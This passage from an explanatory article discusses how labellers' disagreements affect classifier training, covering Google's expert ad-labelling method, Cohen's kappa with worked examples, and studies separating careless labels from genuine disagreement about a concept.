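| Paid to play | By hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | By hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

These gains are uncertain because each row covers only four or five people. The gap between the two groups' zero-shot scores for healthy food is more striking. Both groups started from the same name and short description, but the zero-shot classifier scored 0.48 against one group's labels and 0.82 against the other's. The first group agreed that about 33% of the images the classifier accepted were healthy, and the second agreed on 73%. People who use the same term may therefore need very different classifiers.

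Labeling a borderline image rules out rival concepts for the model and makes the user choose between concepts they hadn't yet told apart. The intended concept isn't fully formed until the user has made some of these choices, and labels given before a choice may contradict later ones.

People can sometimes convey a preference faster by writing a prompt than by labelling examples. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments. They had 15 minutes for each of three methods: labelling comments, writing keyword rules, and writing prompts for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Prompts gave the best filters, with an F1 score 0.14 higher than labelling. But on average the prompts reached 95% of their best score within five minutes, and people then struggled to express finer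 distinctions. Many resorted to pasting example comments into the prompt.

Participants found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't say what was wrong with it. One participant worried that if all the comments happened to mention Texas, the filter might just learn to look for Texas, a spurious feature.

### Near-identical ads with opposite labels

In a company, usually only a few specialists know what the intended concept covers, and their time is expensive. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google decides which ads its policy experts should label.

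A language model first labels a very large number of ads, using a prompt that describes the forbidden content, such as clickbait. A program then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the program finds the closest pairs of ads with opposite labels and sends them to the experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritises those that cover more of the range of ads.

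When the model gives opposite labels to two nearly identical ads, the pair shows where the model currently draws the line. If the experts give both ads the same label, the model was wrong about one of them, but if they label the ads differently, the policy depends on some small difference between the two. Labelling randomly chosen ads would seldom find such cases. Under 1% of ordinary ads are clickbait, so 500 random ads would contain fewer than five clickbait ads, whereas about 40% of the ads in the experts' final sets were violations.

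The program randomly splits the experts' labels into one set for fine-tuning the model and another for evaluating it. It then repeats the search with the fine-tuned model until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

### How Cohen's kappa measures agreement

Krause and Chang don't assume that every ad has a correct label, so they measure agreement instead of accuracy. They use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

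κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree. The chance level, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each gave as many "yes" and "no" labels as before, but to random items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two experts label 100 ads and each calls 40 of them clickbait. They agree on 90 ads, calling 35 clickbait and 55 benign. By chance, both would say "clickbait" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the ads and "benign" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, a total of 52%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.79.

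Now suppose that each expert calls only 5 of the 100 ads clickbait and that they again agree on 90. Chance agreement is now 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. This makes sense because these numbers are only possible if the experts never agree that an ad is clickbait. James's *Counting on Consensus* also discusses how label imbalance affects reliability estimates. The imbalance makes it hard to compare kappa on a balanced set of ads with kappa on ordinary traffic.

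Google's experts had an average kappa of 0.81 on the easier of two tasks and 0.78 on the harder one. As in the first example, that means they disagreed on about one ad in ten. Crowd workers agreed with the experts much less, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.41.

### A few hundred expert labels against 100,000

Krause and Chang fine-tuned two small language models, Gemini Nano-1 with 1.8 billion parameters and Nano-2 with 3.25 billion. They used either about 100,000 crowd labels per task or a few hundred expert labels. The table gives each model's kappa with the experts:

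| Task | Model | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Nano-1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | Nano-2 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | Nano-1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | Nano-2 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with 250 to 450 expert labels. The smaller one did no better than it had with crowd labels, although it needed far fewer labels. That saving is less impressive because the kappa it had to match was only 0.13, which is close to chance. The larger model may already have represented the distinctions that the experts cared about, but two models are too few to show this. Krause and Chang report that larger models in production have needed up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality, but they don't give scores for those models.

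The expert labels differed from the crowd labels in three ways. They came from better-informed people, they covered ads close to the model's boundary, and about 40% were positive, compared with about 5% of the crowd labels. Krause and Chang also tested the models on ads selected by the same process, which favours models trained on such ads. A comparison with a model trained on crowd labels for the same few hundred ads would have tested the experts' knowledge more fairly. The results also don't show how the models compare on ordinary traffic.

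The "under 500" figure includes only training examples. The experts also labelled test ads, about 250 for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. Because they worked in pairs, the total was roughly 1,300 judgments for the easier task and 800 for the harder one, still far fewer than 100,000.

In Krause and Chang's experience, a small set of labels reliably beats crowd labels only if its kappa is above 0.8.

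### Careless labels and different concepts

If one expert labels an ad "clickbait" and another labels the same ad "benign", no concept fits both labels, so the version space is empty. The next step depends on why they disagree, which kappa doesn't measure.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the possible reasons by asking what would happen if people labelled the same item again and then reviewed their answers. They use the example of two people who decide whether remarks are offensive:

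- **Two concepts.** One person calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times, the other calls it inoffensive both times, and each stands by the answer.
- **A slip.** Both think "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" is inoffensive, but one of them labels it offensive the first time and not the second.
- **A stable error.** Both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it in remarks such as "Whatever you say, boss".
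- **An ambiguous item.** Neither person can settle on an answer for "Oh, that's just perfect", because it depends on the context.

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but doesn't resolve disagreement about the concept. Suppose 60% of labellers think sarcasm is inoffensive and 40% think it is offensive. The split on a sarcastic remark will stay near 60 to 40 no matter how many of them label it. The split alone doesn't show that they disagree about the concept, because a group who all share one concept but make random mistakes 40% of the time would produce the same split.

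To tell these groups apart, we have to know who gave which label. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive will label all ten of ten sarcastic remarks offensive, while someone who picks between the two labels at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that. A dataset that keeps only the majority label discards this information.

A majority vote also hides the smaller group's concept. In a simulation for *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for separating real disagreement from noise, 20% of the labellers belong to a minority that disagrees with the majority on some items, and each item gets five labels. Even if nobody is careless, the minority's answer wins the vote on only about 6% of the items that divide the groups, and more labels per item would lower that share. A classifier trained on these votes would learn the majority's concept, even if the minority's was the intended one.

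Real data usually contains both careless labels and real disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four people judge whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences chosen because earlier labellers had disagreed about them. The four also wrote down their reasons, and two months later they reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. For 37.6% of the pairs, at least one person rejected a label they had given. Many other disagreements survived the review, so correcting mistakes wouldn't have produced a single answer for every pair.

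Chew and colleagues propose using reviews like these to find out whether labellers share a concept. If approval depends mostly on the item, the labellers probably agree about the concept and find some items difficult. If certain people consistently approve each other's labels and reject other people's, the labellers are probably using several concepts.

### When one person's labels disagree

Using one person's labels avoids disagreement between people, but that person may still change their mind. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends having people label some items twice to measure how stable their labels are.

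*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) gives an extreme example. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return", then repeated the task up to ten months later. Although the expert had invented the seven categories, the kappa between the first and second sets of labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. Agreement on where segments began was much higher, at 0.47 to 0.73. This was one person doing an unusually interpretive task, and most people are surely more consistent when labeling concrete objects such as stop signs. Still, the result shows that labels from one careful expert may not describe a single concept.

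In a company, somebody usually has the authority to settle disagreements about what a label means. Suppose one expert thinks an ad is clickbait only if it withholds information, and another thinks any exaggeration is enough. A thousand more labels from the two of them wouldn't resolve this, but one ruling on an exaggerated ad that withholds nothing would, as long as both experts then apply it to similar ads. Policies also change, which is why Krause and Chang think the ability to retrain on a handful of examples is especially valuable. After a change, the old labels on affected ads become evidence for the wrong concept, so someone has to find and replace them.
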